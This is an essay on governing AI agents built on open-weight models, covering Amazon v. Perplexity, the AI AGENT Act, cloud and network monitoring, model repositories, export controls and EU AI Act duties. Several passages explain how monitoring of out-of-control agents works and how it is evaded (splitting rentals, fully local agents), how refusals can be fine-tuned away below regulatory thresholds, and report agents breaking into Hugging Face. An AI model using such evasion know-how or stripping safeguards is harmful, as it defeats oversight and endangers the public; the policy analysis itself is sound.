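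Checking by websites and services also works only for actions whose acceptability depends on facts that somebody can confirm. Releasing software and prescribing drugs meet this condition, but publishing an insulting article does not. A site that demanded evidence before every post would be requiring prior approval for speech.

### What Amazon v. Perplexity changed

All of these checks assume that a service may turn an agent away. Amazon tried to do so using US anti-hacking law, but lost an important stage of the case in August 2026. The defendant, Perplexity, is an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to interact with the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string (text that identifies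 browser software) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon's site. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, cancelled that order on 4 August.

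The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" refers to a person and that the assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

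Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win these claims, but they did not make a final decision on them because the appeal concerned only a temporary order. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

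The judges limited their decision to the two anti-hacking laws and the facts of the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. A fully local agent fits those exceptions even less than Comet does, because no company's server sends it instructions. By the same reasoning, it is the operator who accesses the site, not the developer of the model or framework.

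That still leaves the operator open to legal claims. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can be effective. Ropes & Gray point out that LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could also bring anti-hacking claims against users themselves. The judges were uneasy about that prospect, and they read the CFAA narrowly partly because Amazon's interpretation might make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

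Amazon has little reason to sue its own customers. The ruling took away a legal option against the company that supplies the agent, but Amazon can still check visitors, close accounts, limit the rate of requests or demand a fresh login. The ruling also does not require any site to serve an agent.

The ruling may still make checking harder. Miller writes in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* (2026) that developers now have a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Such agents most resemble ordinary customers. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would instead require AI-powered stealth crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, usually in bulk, so the rule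 might not cover an agent that shops for one person.

### The gatekeeping objection

A site that can refuse dangerous agents can also refuse competitors. Amazon has its own assistant, Alexa, and presumably prefers that customers use it. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* raises the concern that large technology companies could use security as a pretext for excluding rivals. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of anti-hacking law. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

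Websites could exclude home-built agents unintentionally. A shop might reasonably accept only agents on a card network's list to limit fraud, without considering people who run their own. To shop there, those people would have to use a large company's agent and give up the privacy they wanted.

Sites can reasonably reply that someone has to decide which automated visitors are hostile, and that server owners should do it because they see the attacks and pay for the damage. Goldman accepts that server operators need this power to defend themselves, but expects them to claim more of it than they need.

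A dispute over telephone equipment suggests a compromise. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) recalls the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission made telephone monopolies let customers connect their own devices to the network. The commission later set technical standards for these devices, so manufacturers had to satisfy a public rule rather than the telephone company. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone stays the same after it passes a test, while an operator can change her agent's model by editing one line of a settings file.

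### Could a home-built agent register under the AI AGENT Act?

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a public rule of this kind for agents in the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft he released on 29 June. The draft would give users of the largest online platforms a right to appoint an agent to act for them. Platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

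The draft calls such an agent a "custodial user agent". Whoever provides one must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent uses the interface. The definition of a provider expressly includes a user who operates an agent only on her own behalf. Under this wording, the operator with OpenClaw and a downloaded Qwen model could register.

Registration might be fairly easy. The draft allows, but does not require, the FTC to let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the requirements. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly state whether the provider's agent could use the interface in the meantime, which matters because six months is a long wait for software that changes every week.

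She would also have to show that her agent meets the draft's duties to protect the user's data, act with reasonable care, follow the user's directions and keep real-time records of its actions. These duties are meant to protect a customer from a company, so they lose much of their purpose when the provider and the user are the same person. A fully local agent would satisfy some of them easily, since it wouldn't send her data to a model company that could sell it.

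The draft's registration requirements don't cover the model, so someone who had removed its safeguards could still register, as long as the agent served her faithfully and kept its records. Platforms could deny access to an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, but only after it had done harm. Registration would therefore be better evidence that an agent serves its user faithfully than that it is safe for anyone else.

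The draft might not help an agent's victims identify its operator either. CyberScoop reported that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, but the draft contains no explicit duty to do so. It calls for verifiable requests and for standards on checking an agent's identity and registration status. The FTC could require a link to the operator in its rules.

The draft would give independent agents more protection from gatekeeping by platforms than they have now. A platform could set only the security standards it reasonably needs to address a threat, and it would have to file them with the FTC for publication. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to explain why, report the refusal and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could then appeal to the FTC. Fees would have to be proportionate to the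 platform's costs and risks. A company could use these procedures more easily than a hobbyist, who may prefer to let the agent use her browser without telling the platform.

Goodman doubts that the FTC is a neutral referee. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and she thinks the registration requirement may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. She also warns that nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. Europe has similar rules requiring large platforms to open their systems to others, and they have been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

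Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the bill assumes consumers will get their agents from third-party providers. That assumption doesn't fit well with the June clause on people who run their own agents. The wording was already inconsistent in June, because the user's right covers agents "offered by" a provider, and someone who builds an agent for her own use isn't offering it to anyone. A short amendment could settle whether the right covers people who run their own agents.

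Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. The bill provides for a separate entrance for agents, with its own security conditions. Operators would have a reason to use that entrance if it worked better than the ordinary website. If it were slower or more restrictive, their agents could keep using the ordinary website, and the platform would still have to guess which visitors are human.

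### Where nobody checks

An operator can often choose a service that doesn't check identity. MJ Rathbun's article, for example, appeared on a blog that anyone could have set up. Unlike a bank, a small forum or a cheap web host may lose nothing when an agent misbehaves, and a social network that earns money from activity may even gain. Identity checks also drive away some legitimate users, so a service that adopts them may lose business to competitors that don't.

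Some agents bypass a website's checks by breaking in. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by exploiting weaknesses in its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Those agents ran on OpenAI's hosted models, but an intruder using a downloaded model would exploit the same kinds of weaknesses. Stronger passwords and faster repairs of security flaws would help against such an attack, but a register of well-behaved agents would not.

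Other harms involve no service at the time they occur. An agent can search stolen files for blackmail material on a disconnected computer. It can make sexual images of a real person, or study a published security fix and write an attack on machines that have not yet installed it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A service may be able to intervene later, when the operator demands payment, posts the images or launches the attack. But the operator can carry out that last step by hand, so a check designed to detect agents would not catch it.

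## Can cloud companies, model repositories or export rules fill the gap?

A repository may supply an agent's weights, a cloud company may rent out the hardware to run it, and governments can restrict what both offer. They have the most influence over large deployments and models not yet published, but can do very little about an operator who already has the weights on her own computer.

### What a cloud company can see

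Chan and colleagues propose that cloud companies look for large deployments and ask the operators to prove that they have safeguards such as monitoring and logs. They focus on scale because one person with thousands of agents can do much more harm than a person with one, and because thousands of agents use enough hardware to stand out. Cloud companies buy and run hardware in bulk, so renting from them can cost less than owning the same machines. Many large deployments are therefore likely to run where a cloud company could notice them.

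A cloud company can spot heavy use without reading a customer's data. It knows which chips the customer rents, how many and for how long, and it can measure how busy the chips are and how much data enters and leaves. Irregular bursts of work at all hours might suggest a model is answering requests, whereas training tends to keep many chips busy continuously. But a translation service, a customer-service chatbot and a group of agents can all produce similar bursts. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask the customer or look at the data.

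Hardware use is also a poor guide to the number of agents. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, so one copy needs at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, even if it serves a single agent. At the same precision, a model with 35 billion parameters fits on one such chip, leaves more than 60 gigabytes free, and can serve many agents at once. If a cloud company questioned every customer with more than 16 chips, it would question a researcher testing Kimi K3 and overlook a spammer running dozens of small agents on one chip. Someone who needed 30 chips could also avoid questions by renting 15 from each of two companies.

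The cloud company would then have to check the customer's answers. One way is attestation, in which a customer could prove that a machine had loaded an approved program that keeps logs. This is more practical in the cloud than on home computers because data-centre chips are more likely to support it. However, the same chips can encrypt a customer's work while it runs, so the cloud company would have to rely on that program for an accurate record of what the agents do.

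These checks could expose a lot of private business. For agent records in general, Chan and colleagues suggest giving outsiders only as much detail as their purpose requires. A regulator might normally receive only totals, and would have to show an independent adjudicator a compelling need before seeing a named customer's records. They point to the US commodities regulator, which collects identifying information only on traders above a certain volume. A similar threshold would spare small operators, but the checks could still harm competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out hardware and also sell their own AI models, so they would learn what their rivals are doing by asking detailed questions about customers' agents.

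### Checking who rents the machine

Cloud companies could also verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers, recording their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the AI training reports.

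The proposal was a poor fit for agents built on open-weight models. Its reporting duty covered training, and running a downloaded model requires none. An American operator would only have had to show that she was not a foreign customer, and anyone could have rented computing power from a company the rule did not cover.

Unlike a search for large deployments, identity checks can cover a customer who rents a single chip. If a victim traced an attack to a rented machine, the cloud company could give the police a verified name. Without the checks, the company may have only an email address and a prepaid card. But checking every customer could deter journalists or dissidents who have good reasons to rent a server anonymously.

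### Traffic to the companies that host models

Bollinger and colleagues would look at network traffic instead. They list 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, and describe traffic to companies that host models as the most reliable structural one. They expect frontier agents to keep depending on a few such companies, because developers increasingly improve results by having models compute for longer on each problem, which requires a lot of hardware on each run. A server with no business reason to contact a model host would then look suspicious.

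It is less clear who could watch for these contacts. Bollinger and colleagues write that monitors would need no privileged access, but also compare the method to signals intelligence, in which governments intercept communications. An outside researcher can look up who owns a server but usually can't see the traffic that leaves it. Cloud companies and model hosts can see some of it, but Bollinger and colleagues note that these are not the organisations now looking for AI safety risks. They rate the method's feasibility as only medium and call for agreements under which infrastructure companies would share data with independent monitors.

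The method could reach hybrid agents whether there is one or a thousand, because each has to contact its model's host. A fully local agent sends no such traffic, because its model runs on the operator's own machine.

Monitoring would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Even when encryption hides the content, records of who contacts which model host, and when, reveal a lot about a person's work and habits. If a government collected these records widely, privacy-minded operators would have another reason to run their models at home, where this monitoring does not work.

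### What repositories allow

Most people who run an open-weight model probably get it from Hugging Face or a similar repository, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a repository controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploaded files, and which access restrictions it offers or enforces.

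Hugging Face forbids some material, including malicious software and sexual content involving children. It also lets uploaders "gate" a model, which requires visitors to log in, share contact details and accept the uploader's terms before they can download it. The uploader can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta gates its Llama models. Gating gives the developer a list of the people who requested the model, but the list doesn't include anyone who later got a copy from them.

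Model repositories can remove models for dangerous behaviour. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained the language model on posts from a notoriously offensive message board and had already used it to run automated accounts there. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads.

Hugging Face evidently does not remove models just for lacking safeguards, since researchers have found thousands there that are openly labelled "uncensored". A ban on such models would be easy to write, but it would hinder people who need examples to study how safeguards fail, and some defenders who need a model that will not refuse to discuss an attack. Uploaders could also get round a ban on labels by giving their models less obvious names, and the repository would then have to test the models rather than rely on their labels.

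### After a removal

A repository can delete its own copy of a model but not copies held elsewhere. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first Llama models only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but BitTorrent has no central server from which a company can delete a file.

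Copies also reappear on the same site. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Other users soon uploaded it again. Runway had removed the model voluntarily, so Hugging Face had no particular reason to block the copies. A repository could check new uploads against the hash of a banned file, but this would miss any copy that someone had compressed or fine-tuned.

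An operator who wants a removed model has to find a copy and decide whether to trust it. She can use the original hash to confirm that a stranger's file is genuine. Download time is a minor obstacle. At 100 megabits per second, a 17.5-gigabyte model takes about 23 minutes. Kimi K3 takes about 31 hours, but that would presumably not deter anyone with enough hardware to run it.

Removal therefore works best against casual users, and when the repository acts before many people have downloaded the model. It affects small deployments as much as large ones, since both need a copy of the model. Stricter moderation would give a few private companies considerable power over which models researchers and small businesses can find.

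### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that many people depend on and few suppliers control. Weights that anyone can download from several countries are no longer a chokepoint.

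US export rules have mostly not restricted published weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever the destination. It did not control open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration later adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

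In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use them, even inside the United States. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether access to a hosted model is legally an export. Even if it is, the developer of an open-weight model could not respond as Anthropic did, because it cannot switch off copies that others run.

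A similar rule for open-weight models would have to apply at download, so the developer or repository would need to identify each person who wanted a copy. A Just Security article on software export bans says this would destroy "the core of open access" and that export controls do little about misuse at home. For example, an American who downloads a model in Ohio and runs an agent there hasn't exported anything.

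Hardware controls are more promising. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strong controls, lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how as the points to defend. It argues that good controls delay China's development of frontier AI and raise its costs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek, which found ways to do more with less computing power. Schiffer (Just Security, August 2026) sees value in controls on chip-making equipment but doubts that they can still decide who leads in AI.

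These accounts are compatible. Export controls on chips can delay the next large open-weight model, and a few months' delay gives software companies time to fix the flaws it could exploit. They can also make it more expensive to run a big model for thousands of agents. They have no effect on weights people have already downloaded, or on an operator who owns a gaming graphics card. They also reduce American manufacturers' sales and may encourage foreign developers to build their own chips.

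### The dispute over Chinese models

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, suggested that the United States should not impose export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026 he was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing American technology.

Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Kratsios said the company had carried out large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, were "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubts that distillation fully explains the dispute. American AI companies also lose business to cheap, capable open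 models. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

The Entity List would have had little effect on the agents in question. It restricts what American companies may send to a listed organisation, so it could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, but it does not by itself forbid anyone from downloading Moonshot's models. Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans from dealing with the company, but US law exempts "informational materials" from many sanctions, and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

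Officials had also considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report that Buytaert cites. More than 230 companies and organisations then signed an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia and Microsoft (2026) published. The letter argues that reliance on closed models leaves critical technology with a few companies, which weakens competition and creates single points of failure. It says open weights let many more researchers test a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as open-source software benefits from public inspection.

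Some signatories had a commercial interest, including Nvidia, which sells the chips on which people run open models. But good evidence supports the argument about research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted frontier models. Uren reports that the models' safeguards hindered the analysis, because the hosts could not tell whether real attack commands came from an attacker or a victim. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Hugging Face's agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

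The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because programmers can find and fix a faulty line of source code, but nobody can yet find a dangerous ability among billions of weights and remove it cleanly. The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would avoid needless rules, but if a harm is first demonstrated after the weights are published, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

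Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement summarised by Buytaert. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Uren, however, cites an Axios report in which one anonymous source close to the administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. The report relies on that single source for the claim and does not show which companies were involved.

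The American debate was about competition with China as well as safety. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give away models to sell the products and services around them, which leaves users dependent. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban, which it expects to weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and to invite retaliation.

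### What a ban would involve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. The answers depend on who would have to comply with the ban, and there are at least four possibilities.

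| What the law forbids | Whom it reaches | What happens to a fully local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing certain models | Developers within the country | It keeps running; its operator cannot get newer models from those developers |
| Hosting or distributing them | Repositories and cloud companies within the country | It keeps running; new copies are harder to find |
| Using them in business or government | Organisations that auditors and regulators can inspect | It keeps running if a private person operates it |
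| Possessing them | Everyone | It becomes illegal, but the police have to find it |

The first two rules could be fairly easy to enforce, because they bind organisations that the government can identify. They would limit large deployments most, because those need reliable suppliers. The third could have prevented Hugging Face from investigating the July attack as it did. Only the fourth applies directly to a hobbyist with a downloaded model, and enforcing it seriously would mean searching private computers for files that millions of people may have obtained legally.

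Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. He wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that crossed this threshold, though he expected one eventually. His standard protects research and competition, but it may be too demanding, because a government would need clear evidence about a model's worst uses before anyone outside the company had tried it.

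His second condition depends heavily on other countries. If the United States alone blocks a type of model, people may get a similar one from China. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are Chinese, so if Beijing stopped new releases, that could affect what operators can download more than a decision in Washington would. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the matter is undecided. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Any Chinese limit would apply to future models, and existing copies of Qwen and GLM would continue to work.

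### Testing, licences and free speech

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favors mandatory safety testing for any model, whatever its origin. He also thinks the campaign for open weights went too far. By his account, Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association fought possible restrictions on Chinese models, and their success seems to have helped keep all open-weight models out of the US government's risk review.

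A testing requirement would burden developers less than a ban, and it would apply while they could still change their plans. The United States could not easily make Moonshot submit a model for testing before publishing it in China. But it could forbid American repositories and cloud companies from supplying models that had not passed, which would affect large customers more than determined individuals.

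A rule that bars developers from publishing a model until it passes a test turns the test into a licence, which raises a constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects free speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to share an encryption program he had written, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. As an article in Lawfare recounts, a district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

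Model weights may differ from source code because people can read code but learn almost nothing from a list of billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so the government can restrict their transfer because of what they enable. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. A more cautious Lawfare article warns that laws may fail in court if legislators are not precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating.

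Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not courts later decide that weights are speech. When US courts have allowed licensing of speech, as they once did for films, they have required clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and have put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. These protections would also help small developers, for whom a long wait for a decision is hardest.

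A licensing system would still need a rule for modified models. Anyone can fine-tune a licensed model and upload the result, and Hugging Face already holds more than two million repositories. Requiring a test for every new version would put hobbyists and university researchers through the same process as Alibaba. But if modified versions were exempt, someone could strip the safeguards from an approved model and republish it without a test. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing a model with its safeguards removed, as some developers do before release, and licensing it only if that version is safe enough.

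## What does the law ask of whoever runs the agent?

The law can hold an operator responsible even when the model's developer has no control over the agent. The operator's duties before any harm occurs depend mostly on what the agent is used for. Under the EU AI Act, a private person running an agent at home has almost no duties, while a firm using the same software to choose employees will have many from December 2027. If the agent causes harm, the victim can sue either operator, but usually has to prove that the operator was careless.

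Suppose three operators in the European Union all start with the OpenClaw framework and the Qwen3.6 27B model. A hobbyist has her agent answer personal email and fix bugs in free software. A firm of 15 people uses its agent to sort job applications. A software company trains the model further, puts its own name on the agent and sells it to other businesses.

### Provider or deployer?

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system professionally. One organisation can be both provider and deployer.

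Alibaba is the provider of the Qwen model, and the software company is the provider of the agent it sells. The recruiting firm looks like a deployer, though its use of the agent also makes it a provider. The hobbyist is not a deployer.

It is slightly unclear whether a hobbyist who builds an agent for her own use is its provider. Article 2(10) exempts private individuals from the duties of deployers but does not mention those of providers, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so on a literal reading she might be. However, it is doubtful that connecting two downloaded programs counts as developing a system, or that a private person puts one into service "under her own name". If she were a provider, her main duty would be to design the agent so that the people it writes to know they are dealing with AI.

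She would become a deployer if she started to use the agent for paid work. This would add few duties, because most deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems. One exception is Article 50, which requires deployers to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A freelance journalist's agent could fall under this rule, but a hobbyist's would not.

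### The limits of the open-source exemptions

Article 2(12) of the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the Act's prohibitions or the transparency rules in Article 50. OpenClaw's MIT licence therefore does not exempt an operator from the rules on recruitment.

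A separate exemption covers general-purpose models. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under an open licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

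These exemptions spare volunteers and researchers a good deal of paperwork, but downstream firms need some of it. A company that turns Qwen into a high-risk system must describe how the system works and how it may fail. Alibaba may have no duty to provide that information, and Article 25(4) also exempts suppliers of open-source tools from having to agree in writing to help. The company would have to rely on the model card, and model cards are often vague about risks.

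### Screening job applicants

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as putting files in date order. That exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agent that ranks applicants by their experience and likely performance would almost certainly be high-risk.

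Neither Alibaba nor OpenClaw's maintainers offer their software specifically for recruitment. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The 15-person firm would therefore have to set up a risk management process, write technical documentation, test the agent's accuracy and security, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. The firm can do the assessment itself for recruitment systems, and small companies may use simplified technical documentation.

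The firm is also the deployer, which gives it further duties under Article 26. It must assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor how the agent works, and make sure the data it supplies is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. With a fully local agent, the firm controls all of these logs and should store them where the agent cannot overwrite them.

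None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other stand-alone uses. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

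Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A firm that installs its agent in 2027 might avoid the duties for a while, but it could lose the exemption by switching models or giving the agent new powers.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. One of its examples is online recruitment without human intervention. Discrimination law also applies whether a manager or an agent rejects an applicant. In the United States, Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in recruitment. All these rules bind the firm as an employer, so they apply even though no AI company supervises the software.

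### Selling a modified agent

The software company is the provider of the agent because it sells the agent under its own name. This does not automatically make it the provider of the underlying model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

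Few companies will reach that threshold. Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.6 27B, training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The threshold would be a third of that, 1.9 × 10^24, so a company modifying the model would have to train it on another 12 trillion tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attempts to undo the filtering used 300 million tokens, 40,000 times fewer.

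If the company cannot find out how much computation Alibaba used, it may instead compare its own computation with a third of 10^23 operations. Training a 27-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens takes about 4.9 × 10^19 operations, nearly 700 times less than that threshold. A company can therefore remove a model's refusals without becoming a model provider. The threshold is based on the amount of training a company does, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

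The company still has duties as the agent's provider. If the agent deals directly with people, the company must design it so that they are told it is AI, unless this is obvious. The text, images, audio and video it generates must also carry a machine-readable mark. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August. The Omnibus did not change the Act's general application date of 2 August, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains.

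These transparency duties depend on customers leaving the software unmodified. A customer who runs the agent on their own machine could delete the line that makes it introduce itself as AI. Article 50 requires the provider to include such a notice but does not generally require the deployer to keep it. Even if the notice remains, it would not have to name the operator.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The prohibition applies to selling, putting into service and using such a system. Because of the personal-use exclusion, a private individual who makes these images at home may fall outside the Act, but criminal law can still apply.

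The table shows the result for the three operators.

| Operator | Role under the AI Act | Main duties | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Normally neither provider nor deployer | None for personal use | None |
| Firm that screens applicants | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Risk management, documentation, conformity assessment, registration, human oversight, logs and notice to applicants | 2 December 2027 |
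| Company that sells the agent for general office work | Provider of an AI system | Notice that people are dealing with AI; machine-readable marks on output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |

If the company marketed its agent for recruitment, it would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, and its customers would mostly be deployers. It can reduce its exposure by stating clearly that customers must not use the agent for high-risk purposes. A customer who uses it for such a purpose anyway becomes the provider, and the company has no duty under Article 25 to hand over its documentation.

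### How well the Act fits agents

EU legislators wrote the AI Act before agents were widely used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people involved have distinct roles. These assumptions suit a loan-scoring program better than an agent that plans its own steps and picks up new tools.

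Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. The hobbyist's agent can read her mail, run commands and publish text without falling into any category in Annex III. The Act classifies an agent by its declared purpose, even though the harm it could do depends at least as much on its accounts and permissions.

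Gardhouse and colleagues also find that relatively little of the Act deals with malicious misuse. The code of practice for general-purpose models is much stricter about misuse, but it is voluntary and applies to model providers, who can do little about a model once people have downloaded it. An operator who sets out to defraud people has no reason to follow either the code or the Act.

The Act's human oversight rules pose a different problem, because people use agents to avoid supervising every step, and a requirement to watch each action would remove much of that benefit. A workable compromise for the recruiting firm might be to let the agent read and summarise applications but require a person to approve every rejection. That approval would be meaningful only if the reviewer had time to read some of the applications herself.

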